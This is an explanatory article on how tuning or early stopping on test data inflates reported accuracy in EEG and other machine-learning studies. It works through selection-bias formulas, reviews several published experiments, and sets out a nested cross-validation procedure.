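Test-set tuning can happen unintentionally, often because of how the training code is set up. Leave-one-subject-out evaluation splits the data into two groups, the left-out person's recordings and everyone else's. A typical training program also takes two groups, a training set and a validation set, so the obvious choice is to use the left-out person as the validation set. The program then evaluates the model on that person after every epoch, stops training when the score stops improving, restores the best checkpoint and prints its "validation accuracy". The researcher reports that number as accuracy on a new person.

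A software library can do the same thing by default. LibEER, the emotion-recognition library by Liu and colleagues, reports the best test score reached at any point in training unless the user provides a validation set, in which case it tests the checkpoint that did best on that set. Liu and colleagues criticise the practice of reporting the best test score and use a validation set in their own benchmark. But they rebuilt the published networks with splits such as 14 people for training and one for testing, which left nobody for validation. The 76.29% they obtained for DAN would therefore be a best test score under the library's rule.

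Researchers can also tune settings by hand on the test people. *Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning* (Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who keeps changing how many layers of a pretrained network stay frozen until the test accuracy looks good enough. In effect, the developer is using the test set for validation.

### How large the bias is

Selection bias is the amount by which a reported score is too high because it was the best of several. Suppose that every checkpoint from a run has a true accuracy of 60% on one person, who supplies 100 test trials. The standard error of a single checkpoint's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points, so one checkpoint may score 56% and another 65% although they are equally good. Reporting the highest score means reporting the luckiest checkpoint. If K checkpoints have independent scores with standard error s,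 the expected bias is about

bias = c(K) · s

where c(K) is the expected value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints c is 1.54, so the bias is 7.5 points and the researcher would report 67.5% on average for a 60% model.

Testing on more people does not remove this bias if researchers choose the best epoch separately for each person. Each person's score is then about 7.5 points too high, so averaging over 200 people instead of 20 would give a more precise mean that is still about 7.5 points too high.

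Choosing one epoch for everybody biases measured accuracy much less than choosing one for each person. If a researcher picks the epoch with the highest mean accuracy over 20 people, chance errors in individual accuracies partly cancel in each mean. The standard error of each epoch's mean is 4.9/√20, or 1.1 points, and the bias falls to 1.7 points.

| Independent checkpoints | c(K) | Bias, separate epoch for each person | Bias, one epoch for 20 people |
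|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.3 | 2.7 |

Scores from real checkpoints are correlated, because neighbouring epochs give similar models that get mostly the same trials right. Luck shared by all the checkpoints doesn't affect which one is chosen, so the correlation reduces the bias. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to 3.8 points when each test person has a separate stopping epoch and 0.8 when they all share one. The bias is also smaller if the stopping rule monitors the test person's loss while the paper reports accuracy, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the most accurate.

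Other effects work in the opposite direction. Checkpoints can differ in how well they suit a particular person, as well as in luck. Suppose these real differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. Even with unlimited trials, the best of ten independent checkpoints would then be expected to score 6.2 points above the average one. The person would get this accuracy from that checkpoint, but nobody could pick it for a new user without first collecting labelled data from them. With only 100 trials, luck raises the expected gain in measured accuracy to 9.7 points.

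The formula also applies to learning rates, patience and other settings. If the scores were independent, a researcher who tried 20 combinations and kept the one with the best mean over 20 test people would gain about 2 points. So a shared setting tuned on the test people usually inflates the result less than a stopping rule that monitors each test person separately. Many studies may do both, and then the two biases partly add together.

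Kinahan and colleagues used real recordings of 45 trials of imagined movement from one person to train and test 100 simple classifiers, each time with a different random fifth of the trials as the test set. Accuracy averaged 0.62 but ranged from 0.33 to 0.88. Each test set had only nine trials, so the best classifier got eight right and the worst got three. Reporting only the best split would have raised the reported accuracy by 26 percentage points. The experiment doesn't measure generalisation to new people, because all the trials came from one person, but it shows how much choosing the best result can inflate accuracy when the test set is tiny.

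### The same bias in data with nothing to learn

The problem is older than deep learning. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured it in simulated gene data. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features, none of which differed between the classes, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new samples.

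They tuned two classifiers by cross-validation and kept the settings with the lowest error. Shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average, had one setting to tune. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes, had two.

| Classifier | Lowest cross-validation error | True error | Datasets where the gap exceeded 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
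| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

A single study has only one dataset, so the last column matters as much as the averages. In more than a fifth of the simulations, the researcher would have reported an error more than 20 points too low for a classifier that performed at chance.

Varma and Simon explain the bias as follows. If K settings all have the same true error, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to fall above or below it, the lowest estimate is below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. This is 97% for five settings and 99.9% for ten.

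Varma and Simon then repeated the tuning inside an outer loop, so that the sample being tested played no part in choosing the settings. The nested error estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. Removing a sample leaves 19 in its own class and 20 in the other, which makes its own class's average noisier. The sample therefore tends to lie slightly farther from that average, and nested accuracy can come out a little too low. This explanation is likelier than the one Varma and Simon give, which is that each model was trained on 39 samples instead of 40, because the size of the training set cannot change the true error on data with no signal.

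*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the nested procedure back to earlier work by Stone and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice. It also notes that people still tend to report the error from model selection as the selected model's performance.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that when a score is used to choose between models, low variance is at least as important as being right on average, because the choice can overfit to a noisy score. A score from one left-out person is about as noisy as such a score can be.

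### Over 100,000 EEG models

Del Pup and colleagues made the most direct measurement for people. The large drop in EEGNet's accuracy on the Alzheimer's task, described at the start, is one of twelve comparisons in their study. They used three tasks:

- Telling Parkinson's patients who were off medication from healthy people (81 people from two datasets).
- Telling Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy ageing apart (88 people).
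- Recognising real and imagined movements of the left and right fist (106 people), labelled "movement" below.

They trained four networks on each task: EEGNet, ShallowConvNet, DeepConvNet and T-ResNet. Every run had a patience of 15 epochs on the monitored loss.

In ordinary leave-one-subject-out evaluation, the stopping rule monitored results on the person being tested. In the nested form, it monitored results on one of the other people, each in turn. The Alzheimer's task had 88 people, so the nested form took 88 × 87 = 7,656 training runs per network. The nested runs alone total 101,064 across the three tasks and four networks.

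The table gives the median balanced accuracy in percent. The nested medians were calculated from the published medians and relative changes. The last column gives the number of people whose median accuracy over the nested runs was higher than their ordinary score.

| Task | Network | Test person decides stopping | Another person decides | Relative change | People who did better nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
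| Parkinson's | ShallowConvNet | 99.4 | 88.4 | −11% | 0 of 81 |
| Parkinson's | EEGNet | 97.8 | 76.7 | −22% | 2 of 81 |
| Parkinson's | DeepConvNet | 100.0 | 81.7 | −18% | 1 of 81 |
| Parkinson's | T-ResNet | 91.4 | 70.2 | −23% | 2 of 81 |
| Alzheimer's | ShallowConvNet | 88.2 | 63.0 | −29% | 4 of 88 |
| Alzheimer's | EEGNet | 94.4 | 59.9 | −37% | 9 of 88 |
| Alzheimer's | DeepConvNet | 90.6 | 52.4 | −42% | 6 of 88 |
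| Alzheimer's | T-ResNet | 73.9 | 45.1 | −39% | 7 of 88 |
| Movement | ShallowConvNet | 59.0 | 53.6 | −9% | 14 of 106 |
| Movement | EEGNet | 54.1 | 52.3 | −3% | 39 of 106 |
| Movement | DeepConvNet | 58.9 | 52.4 | −11% | 19 of 106 |
| Movement | T-ResNet | 48.9 | 46.0 | −6% | 31 of 106 |

All twelve medians fell, by 11% to 42% in the disease tasks and 3% to 11% in the movement task. In the disease tasks, at most one in ten people did better in the nested runs, compared with the roughly half expected if it made no difference whose data the rule monitored.

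The medians in the disease tasks also do not show the many failures, which would have made a mean much lower. When the test person's data decided when training stopped, EEGNet had a median of 94.4% on the Alzheimer's task, but a quarter of the people scored below 48.4%. For DeepConvNet, a quarter scored below 36.2%.

ShallowConvNet has the highest nested median on all three tasks. When the test person decided stopping, DeepConvNet led on Parkinson's and EEGNet on Alzheimer's, and ShallowConvNet led only on movement, by less than 0.1 points. (The paper's text puts DeepConvNet first on both disease tasks, but its table shows EEGNet ahead on Alzheimer's.)

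The network sizes in Del Pup and colleagues' appendix cast doubt on their conclusion that larger networks gain more from this kind of leakage. They describe ShallowConvNet as the smallest of the four, but the appendix lists about 2,100 weights for EEGNet, 35,000 for ShallowConvNet and 276,000 for DeepConvNet, and T-ResNet has more than a million. EEGNet nevertheless lost more than ShallowConvNet on both disease tasks and more than DeepConvNet on Parkinson's. The learning rates differed up to 25-fold between networks on the same task, which could also explain the differences.

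### Why the disease scores fell so far

Luck in individual windows can't explain the Alzheimer's results. Each person supplied about 196 windows. If the windows were independent, picking the best of 100 independent checkpoints would overstate the accuracy of a 60%-accurate model by about 9 points, whereas EEGNet's median fell by 34 points.

A better explanation, which the study did not test, may be that all the windows from one person have the same label in the disease tasks. A checkpoint that calls most windows "patient" will do well on any patient, whether or not it has learned anything about the disease. A stopping rule that monitors the test person therefore favours checkpoints that lean towards that person's label, whether that is "patient" or "healthy".

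A network that has learned nothing about Parkinson's disease can still score well above chance if training stops at the checkpoint that does best on the test person. For example, the share of windows that it calls "patient" might drift between 30% and 80% during training, whoever the windows come from. If the test person is a patient, the best checkpoint calls 80% of the windows "patient" and scores 80%. If the test person is healthy, the best checkpoint calls 30% of them "patient" and scores 70%. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, the study would report 75% accuracy.

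In the movement task, every person contributes trials from all four classes, so favouring one class gives no advantage. This is consistent with the much smaller falls in that task.

The same mechanism distorts the nested score, because the single validation person also has only one label. In the Alzheimer's task, the validation person and the test person have different diagnoses in about two-thirds of the nested runs. In the Parkinson's task, which has two classes of almost equal size, their diagnoses differ in about half. When they differ, the rule favours checkpoints that lean towards the validation person's diagnosis, which is wrong for the test person. Scores fall more on the Alzheimer's task, as one would expect if these mismatches matter.

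The two columns probably differ both because the ordinary score is too high and because the nested score comes from networks that stopped training at a poor point. The nested score is a fair estimate for a network whose stopping point was chosen using one random person, but few people would want to use such a network. If the validation group contained every diagnosis, accuracy on new people would probably fall between the two columns, which are far apart for Alzheimer's.

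A researcher could test this with the checkpoints from a single set of runs. They would set aside a few people of each diagnosis for validation, train on the rest and apply three stopping rules to each test person, based on monitoring the test person, a single validation person or the whole validation group. The difference between the last two would show how much of the fall comes from relying on one person.

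### Stopping on groups of people

Del Pup and colleagues also ran a ten-fold version, which comes close to that test. They divided the people at random into ten groups of about eight to eleven and compared using the test group to choose the stopping point with using another group. Most groups contain several diagnoses, so a checkpoint can't do well on them just by predicting one label more often.

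On the Alzheimer's data, ShallowConvNet's median was 58.1% when the test group decided when training stopped and 57.1% when another group did. DeepConvNet's fell from 58.8% to 54.4%. These differences of 1.0 and 4.4 points are far smaller than the earlier gaps of 25 and 38 points. The medians are over groups or runs, not individual people, so their levels are hard to compare with those in the earlier table.

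The direction of the difference was still fairly consistent. Each network had 30 test groups, ten for each task, and with no bias the nested median should be higher in about 15 of them. It was higher in only four for ShallowConvNet, five for EEGNet, eight for T-ResNet and nine for DeepConvNet.

The one-label explanation cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. Del Pup and colleagues also trained the networks to recognise sleep deprivation in 71 people, each recorded once after normal sleep and once without it, so everyone supplied both labels. The ten-fold median accuracies still fell by 3 to 7 points when another group, instead of the test people, determined when training stopped. For example, DeepConvNet fell from 67.4% to 60.2%. Ordinary selection bias could produce gaps of that size. In a second additional task, identifying which of four flickering stimuli a person was looking at, accuracy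 was already 94% to 98% and fell by less than 2 points.

The appendix also has a more direct estimate of the bias. In each of ten repetitions, Del Pup and colleagues set aside a tenth of the people and ran the ten-fold evaluation on the rest. They compared each model's score in that evaluation with its score on the people set aside. The table shows the average absolute difference in points.

| Network | Parkinson's, test group / other group | Alzheimer's, test group / other group | Movement, test group / other group |
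|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 8.3 / 8.1 | 9.7 / 9.3 | 3.7 / 3.4 |
| EEGNet | 7.0 / 5.4 | 10.6 / 9.5 | 3.9 / 3.2 |
| DeepConvNet | 7.2 / 5.5 | 9.0 / 6.6 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| T-ResNet | 8.0 / 6.5 | 7.5 / 5.4 | 1.9 / 1.9 |

Stopping on another group gave the smaller error in ten of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.4 points, and the errors had standard deviations of 1.4 to 6.8 points across repetitions. Most of each error is probably noise, because two groups of eight or nine people will differ by several points even without bias, and ignoring the sign makes these differences positive. The results are consistent with a small bias when a group of test people decides the stopping point. Del Pup and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for leave-one-subject-out evaluation because it would have taken too much computing, so nobody has checked the much larger gaps there in the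 same way.

### Seeds, learning rates and the choice of validation people

Del Pup and colleagues used one random seed for the main study and repeated the ten-fold comparison with four other seeds for two of the networks. The seed also determined which people went into which group. These are DeepConvNet's medians on Parkinson's, in percent.

| Seed | Test group decides stopping | Another group decides | Difference |
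|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 54.7 | 7.3 |
| 42 | 74.2 | 65.1 | 9.0 |
| 1234 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 9.7 |
| 3407 | 63.5 | 56.3 | 7.3 |
| 83136297 (main study) | 53.4 | 53.3 | 0.1 |

Changing the seed moved the ordinary median by 21 points, more than twice the largest effect of the stopping rule. With the other four seeds, DeepConvNet learned something about Parkinson's, and stopping on the test group changed the result. With the main seed, it appeared to have learned almost nothing and stopping on the test group made no difference, so a reader who saw only that seed would be misled on both points.

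Someone who chose the seed after seeing the test scores could also gain 9.4 points, the gap in the table between the best of the five ordinary medians and their average.

The ordinary median was higher than the nested one in most pairs, but in three of DeepConvNet's 15 pairs (five seeds on three tasks) the nested median was higher, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. These three contradict Del Pup and colleagues' statement that the ordinary scores were higher for all the seeds. ShallowConvNet was much steadier. On the movement task, its ordinary medians stayed between 54.5% and 56.6%, and the nested ones were 0.6 to 2.6 points lower.

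The test people had some influence on the nested scores too, because they had helped to set the learning rate before they supplied test scores. Accuracy on the validation people in the nested ten-fold scheme decided each learning rate, and each of these people was also a test person in another fold.

Using the test people to choose the learning rates probably matters little for the comparison, because both forms of evaluation used the same rates. It may make all the scores too high, but the bias should be small because everyone shared each choice of learning rate, as with one stopping epoch shared by 20 people. To remove the bias, the researchers would have had to repeat the search for each group of test people, using only data from the others.

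Researchers can still tune to the test set when they use a separate validation person, if they are free to choose who that person is. In the nested runs, each test person has between 80 and 105 scores, one for each possible validation person. Del Pup and colleagues calculated the effect of always keeping the highest score. DeepConvNet's medians would be 100% on Parkinson's, 99% on Alzheimer's and 64% on movement, compared with nested medians of 82%, 52% and 52%. The medians from keeping the highest score are at least as high as the scores from stopping on the test person. A paper could truthfully describe each of those models as trained, validated and tested on different people. Researchers can rule out this kind of tuning only by fixing in advance how they choose validation people.

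### How common the practice is

Published reviews do not seem to count how often studies use test people's data to decide when to stop training. They count other faults, or leakage in general. For example, Del Pup and colleagues report that Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 EEG studies and found that only 27% clearly avoided putting the same person's data in both the training and the test set. That kind of overlap is a different problem from using test people to choose the stopping point.

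Lemoine, Neves Briard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, reviewed 37 studies that diagnosed epilepsy from EEG without relying on visible abnormalities. They rated the risk of bias as high or unclear in every study, and data leakage was among the most common reasons. Kinahan and colleagues report that only eight of the 37 were free of leakage. But the leakage in that review includes testing on training data and selecting features with the test data, and only about 10% of the studies used convolutional networks, so the figure is weak evidence about early stopping.

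The more direct evidence is less systematic. Liu and colleagues criticise "many" emotion-recognition studies but give no number. Del Pup and colleagues say that researchers "frequently" use the same data to decide when to stop training and to calculate the final score. They cite three EEG studies published between 2020 and 2023 as examples, but no survey.

For settings other than the stopping point, *A protocol for trustworthy EEG decoding with neural networks* (Borra, Magosso and Ravanelli, 2025) lists five studies that compared settings only by their effect on test performance. One is an earlier paper by Borra and Magosso. The 2025 paper lists another five that searched for good settings with a separate validation set, and describes these as few. Both lists are examples from its introduction, so their equal length doesn't mean that half the field uses a separate validation set.

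A study can appear on the first list without having tuned its reported result on test data. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (2017), one of the five listed, reported accuracies from an independent test set that played no part in deciding when to stop training. Comparing settings on the test set afterwards becomes test-set tuning only if the authors adopt the best setting and report its score from that same comparison.

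Borra and colleagues raise a similar doubt about seeds. Nine of the ten studies on the two lists trained each model with a single seed, and they say the papers do not make clear whether the authors picked the seed arbitrarily or kept the best of several.

Readers can sometimes tell whether a study had a separate validation group by counting its participants. Kukhilava and colleagues mention a 2024 study that used SEED, an emotion dataset with 15 participants, and put 14 of them in the training set and one in the test set. That left nobody for validation. If such a study used early stopping, the rule must have monitored either some of the training people's data or the test person's. Using the training people's data would make the stopping point less reliable, and using the test person's would inflate the score. If the paper doesn't say which it was, readers would have to check the code or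 ask the authors.

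## Whether tuning on test data changes which method wins

Readers of a comparison often care less about the exact scores than about which method is better. For two methods A and B,

reported lead of A = true lead + (inflation of A − inflation of B) + noise

where inflation is what test-set tuning adds to a method's score. If both methods gain equally, the difference in inflation is zero and only the scores are too high.

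One view is that tuning on test data makes comparisons between methods worthless. Papers rarely say how many settings the researchers tried for each method, so readers can't estimate how much more the tuning inflated one method's score than another's, and that difference may be larger than the winning method's lead. The opposing view is that methods tuned in the same way on the same data gain about the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

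### Reused test sets in image recognition

Worst-case theory supports the first view. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that when a model is designed without consulting the test set, its score is typically off by about 1/√N, where N is the number of test cases. If researchers design t models in advance and test them all at once, the largest error grows only to about √(log t / N). If they design each model after seeing the earlier scores, the largest error can reach about √(t/N). For 1,000 models and 10,000 test images, these limits are 3 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

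In practice, the damage has been much smaller. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Error rates rose by as much as 10–15%, which they attributed mainly to subtle differences between the old and new photographs, but the models kept almost the same order. Roelofs and colleagues found a similar result in about a hundred machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. The order on the public leaderboard predicted the order on hidden data well, even though teams could consult the leaderboard repeatedly. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls both results surprising.

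These test sets were mostly far larger than a typical set of test people. The number of classes may also matter. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a test set with many classes is harder to overfit. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a diagnostic task may have two.

### Tuning 36,000 models both ways

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens when researchers tune every method on the test data. They used two image benchmarks, MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and three language tasks. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared eight networks on each benchmark, in runs with four steps:

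1. Draw a random training set and split the unused examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the weight decay and the seed for the initial weights.
3. Train one model with each combination and score it on both sets.
4. Find the model with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and subtract the first model's test accuracy from the second's.

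The inflation is the difference between the results of the two selection rules. Both rules choose from the same 30 models, so only the choice of rule can cause the difference. The study did 30 runs for each of 40 combinations of network and benchmark, with 30 models per run, and so trained 36,000 models.

The table gives inflation in percentage points, averaged over the eight networks, with the range in brackets. The slope comes from a straight line fitted to the networks' mean accuracies, with accuracy under test tuning plotted against accuracy under validation tuning. A slope of 1 means strong and weak networks gained equally. The rank correlation is 1 if both tuning rules rank the networks in the same order.

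| Benchmark | Test cases | Inflation | Slope | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 (0.72–1.56) | 0.96 | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 (0.08–0.18) | 0.97 | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 (1.26–2.81) | 0.92 | 1.00 (0.91–1.00) |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 (0.99–1.58) | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.91–1.00) |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 (0.20–0.85) | 1.02 | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) |

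Tuning on test data inflated scores in all 40 combinations, but on every benchmark the same network won with validation tuning and with test tuning. Only two pairs of networks ranked next to each other swapped places. On MRPC, MobileBERT led ELECTRA-small by 0.30 points with validation tuning, but ELECTRA-small gained 0.33 points more than MobileBERT from test tuning. On CoLA, XLNet led DistilBERT by 0.14 points with validation tuning, but DistilBERT gained 0.49 points more than XLNet from test tuning.

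The order therefore held because most leads were larger than the differences in inflation between networks. On RTE, tuning on test data raised DistilBERT's score by 1.55 points more than RoBERTa's, but DistilBERT was 14.6 points behind. Many papers on body signals claim leads of only a point or two, which unequal inflation could more easily reverse. CIFAR-10 provides little evidence about ranking, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, because its networks' scores were too far apart for tuning to reorder them.

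The rank correlations also compare averages over 30 random splits, while most studies use only one. Within a single run, switching from validation tuning to test tuning reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of networks on average, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the validation-tuned comparison on a different split reversed more, between 2.5 and 7.2 pairs. In a single study of this kind, the choice of test cases can therefore distort the ranking more than tuning on the test set.

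Inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 combinations, which Fregonara and colleagues take as evidence that it is mild. This comparison is less reassuring when researchers average over many runs, because averaging reduces the noise but not the inflation.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that honest random search on the test set carries less practical risk than worst-case theory predicts. They don't recommend it, and they stress that every method must be treated the same way. Each of 18 of the 40 networks would have ranked at least one place higher if researchers had tuned that network alone on the test data and the others on validation data. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, this advantage would have moved the runner-up into first place.

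### Selection rules on unseen domains

Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test examples from the same pool, so a setting that worked well on one usually worked well on the other. But new people can differ systematically from the people used for validation. The closest parallel in image recognition is domain generalisation, in which researchers train a model on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on a new one, such as sketches.

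Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain. They chose among these combinations in three ways, using validation examples from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, or using examples from the test domain. The table gives average accuracy in percent for plain training and three methods designed for new domains.

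| Method | Training-domain examples | One training domain left out | Test-domain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

Of the nine methods, CORAL came first when tuning used training-domain examples, and MMD came first under the other two tuning rules. IRM rose from eighth place to second when tuning used test-domain examples. The differences in score are small, and most of the reordering comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST. Without it, CORAL leads under both training-domain and test-domain tuning, and IRM trails plain training by 1.1 and 1.8 points respectively.

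In Colored MNIST, the relationship between a digit's colour and its label differs across domains. A model that relies on colour scores well on validation examples from the training domains, while test-domain examples can help identify settings that make it rely on shape. Choosing settings with test-domain examples raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%, but raised that of plain training only from 52.0% to 58.5%.

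Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on a fifth of the test domain and calculated the score on the rest, so luck with individual examples can't explain these gains. The chosen settings suited that domain better, just as some checkpoints suit a particular person better. This kind of gain is largest when a method's settings strongly affect what it learns.

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) also found that tuning on test labels helps some methods more than others. They compared methods that adapt to a new domain using its unlabelled data, on datasets that included EEG from nine people imagining movements. Some methods lost up to 10% accuracy when the researchers chose settings without labels from the new domain. They suggest that these methods have more settings, or more sensitive ones. If every paper tuned on those labels, these methods would look better against their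 rivals than they would in use.

In EEG emotion recognition, Suo and colleagues tested whether the gain from choosing the best checkpoint remained on trials not used to make the choice. Most of the gain disappeared when all the trials came from the same session. When the target trials came from a different session than the training data, part of it could persist, as one would expect if the labels carried real information about the new session. All these tests used people whose data was also used to train the model.

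*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends tuning on the test domain. It reports results tuned this way in its main text and puts results from training-domain validation in an appendix, arguing that practitioners would rarely deploy a model without first checking it on some data from its new setting. That is reasonable for a device that each user calibrates with labelled recordings, but the score then measures performance after calibration, not immediate performance on a new person.

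Recent attempts to improve checkpoint selection without test-domain data have had little effect on accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, proved that no rule can pick the most accurate checkpoint for every possible test domain. If two checkpoints disagree about an input, a domain could contain only that input, with a label that makes either checkpoint right. Their rule takes the checkpoints with nearly the best validation accuracy and picks the one with the most reliable probabilities. It improved the probabilities on new domains but changed accuracy by only 0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to 0.50).

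Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule for choosing settings on two image datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others. Among the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation scores, the rule gives priority to those that do consistently well when each training domain is left out in turn. Across 14 new domains, it beat ordinary validation on five and lost on nine. The mean gain was 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.69 to 0.96, so the test does not show which method is better. The new datasets mattered because Zaveri had designed the rule after seeing test results on the first two, which is a form of test-set tuning even if the rule itself never uses test data.

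Zaveri's development data also suggest how much test-set tuning might add. Across eight test domains, choosing the best of 64 settings by test-domain score gave results 0.94 points higher on average than choosing by ordinary validation. That gain is similar to the inflation in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, although some of Zaveri's gain must be luck.

### When inflation should be equal across methods

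Tuning on test data most plausibly raises both methods' scores equally when a study compares similar networks, tries the same number of settings for each, chooses one setting for all the test people and draws those people from the same population as the validation people. Fregonara and colleagues' experiment was similar to such a study, but had many more independent test cases. Its inflation was between about half and one standard error of a single score, which was small with 11,040 photographs but could be several points with 20 people, even if each person supplies hundreds of windows. When inflation is larger, the same proportional difference in inflation between two methods amounts to more points, so it is more likely to exceed the true lead.

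Choosing a separate checkpoint for each test person makes it much more likely that some networks' scores will be inflated more than others', because a network whose predictions fluctuate more from epoch to epoch has more checkpoints that score well on each person by chance. In Del Pup and colleagues' experiment, the leading network changed on two of three tasks when another person's data determined when training stopped.

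Flexible methods can also gain more from tuning on test data than rigid ones. Linear discriminant analysis with fixed features has no seed, learning rate or checkpoints, so it produces one score. A neural network trained on the same people may produce 100 checkpoints for each of 30 settings. Reporting the best test score for both methods therefore benefits only the network. Fregonara and colleagues' experiment doesn't cover this case, because the eight networks on each benchmark all used the same search ranges.

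Test labels are more useful for tuning when the test people differ more from the validation people. If both groups come from one clinic and were recorded with the same equipment, the best setting for one is probably close to the best for the other. If the test people come from another hospital, quite different settings may work best for them. Methods whose results depend heavily on their settings can then gain the most from tuning on test data, as IRM did on Colored MNIST.

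### Fifty settings against one

Suppose a new method and a baseline both have a true accuracy of 60% at every setting. A researcher tries 50 settings for the new method, keeps the one with the best mean accuracy on 20 test people, and runs the baseline once with its published settings.

Suppose also that each setting's score on each person varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.24 points. The difference between two settings then has a standard deviation of about 6 points from person to person, as in the earlier examples. The chance error of a mean over 20 people is 4.24/√20, or 0.95 points. The best of 50 such means is too high by 2.25 × 0.95, or 2.1 points, on average, by the formula for selection bias. The baseline has only one score, so it has no selection bias, and the researcher would report about 62.1% for the best setting and 60% for the baseline.

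The table gives the expected false lead in points, with one setting for all the test people or a separate choice for each person.

| Settings tried, new method / baseline | 9 people | 20 people | 100 people | Separate choice for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 1 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 50 / 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new method would also win almost every time. All 51 scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the baseline would win in only one study in 51. A significance test gives little protection. With 20 people, the false lead would exceed the 2.7-point threshold from the earlier example in nearly 30% of studies, compared with about 2% if each method had one try.

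In practice, scores from different settings are correlated, which makes the false lead smaller. But as long as all 51 scores are equally correlated, the baseline still wins only one time in 51. Equal tuning removes the false lead here because luck affects both methods equally. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of optimisers, recommends equal tuning opportunities together with frozen test evaluation, which also protects against the unequal inflation described above.

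### An experiment with people as the unit

Repeating Fregonara and colleagues' method, but splitting the data by person instead of by example, would settle much of the dispute for body signals. No published study seems to have done this. Del Pup and colleagues' movement dataset, with 106 people, is large enough for a first attempt. Each run could randomly assign 66 people to training, 20 to validation and 20 to testing, and train eight methods with 30 settings each. The methods should include at least one simple classifier, to test whether flexible methods gain more from tuning on test data.

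The program would save each checkpoint's score on every validation and test person. Researchers could then choose among the same models by the validation group's mean score, by the test group's mean score, or separately for each test person by that person's score. They could also simulate unequal tuning without further training by counting only one of the baseline's settings.

Thirty runs would require at most 7,200 trained models, less than a tenth as many as in Del Pup and colleagues' nested comparison. The main results would be each method's inflation under each rule and the number of pairs of methods that change order within a single run. If inflation differed between methods by much less than the one- or two-point leads that papers often claim, the equal-shift view would hold for this kind of data. Because all 30 runs would use the same 106 people, the result would need confirmation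 on a second dataset, preferably from a disease task in which each person has only one label. Repeating the experiment with test people from another hospital would show how much the result depends on how different the test people are from the validation people.

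## Choosing settings without using the test people

Researchers with hundreds of participants can use one group to choose settings and another for the final test. Most datasets of body signals are too small for this, and nested cross-validation makes better use of a small number of people. It tests on every person, each time using a model whose settings were chosen without that person's data.

### The nested procedure

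These steps choose the learning rate, the schedule and the length of training together.

1. Write down the combinations to try, the score that will decide between them and a rule for ties. For example, four peak learning rates could each be tried with a constant rate for up to 100 epochs, a cosine schedule over 30 epochs and a cosine schedule over 100 epochs, which makes 12 combinations.
2. Set aside one test person, or a group of them.
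3. Divide everyone else into inner groups. Keep all of a person's recordings in the same group. If each person has only one diagnosis, put every diagnosis in every group.
4. For each combination, train once per inner group, using the people in the other inner groups, and score the people in the group left out. With a constant rate, score them after every epoch. With a cosine schedule, score them after the last one.
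5. Average the scores over all these validation people. For a constant rate, take the epoch with the best average. Then pick the combination with the best average.
6. Train a new model with that combination and length on everyone except the test person.
7. Score the new model once on the test person.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until everyone has been a test person, then average the scores.

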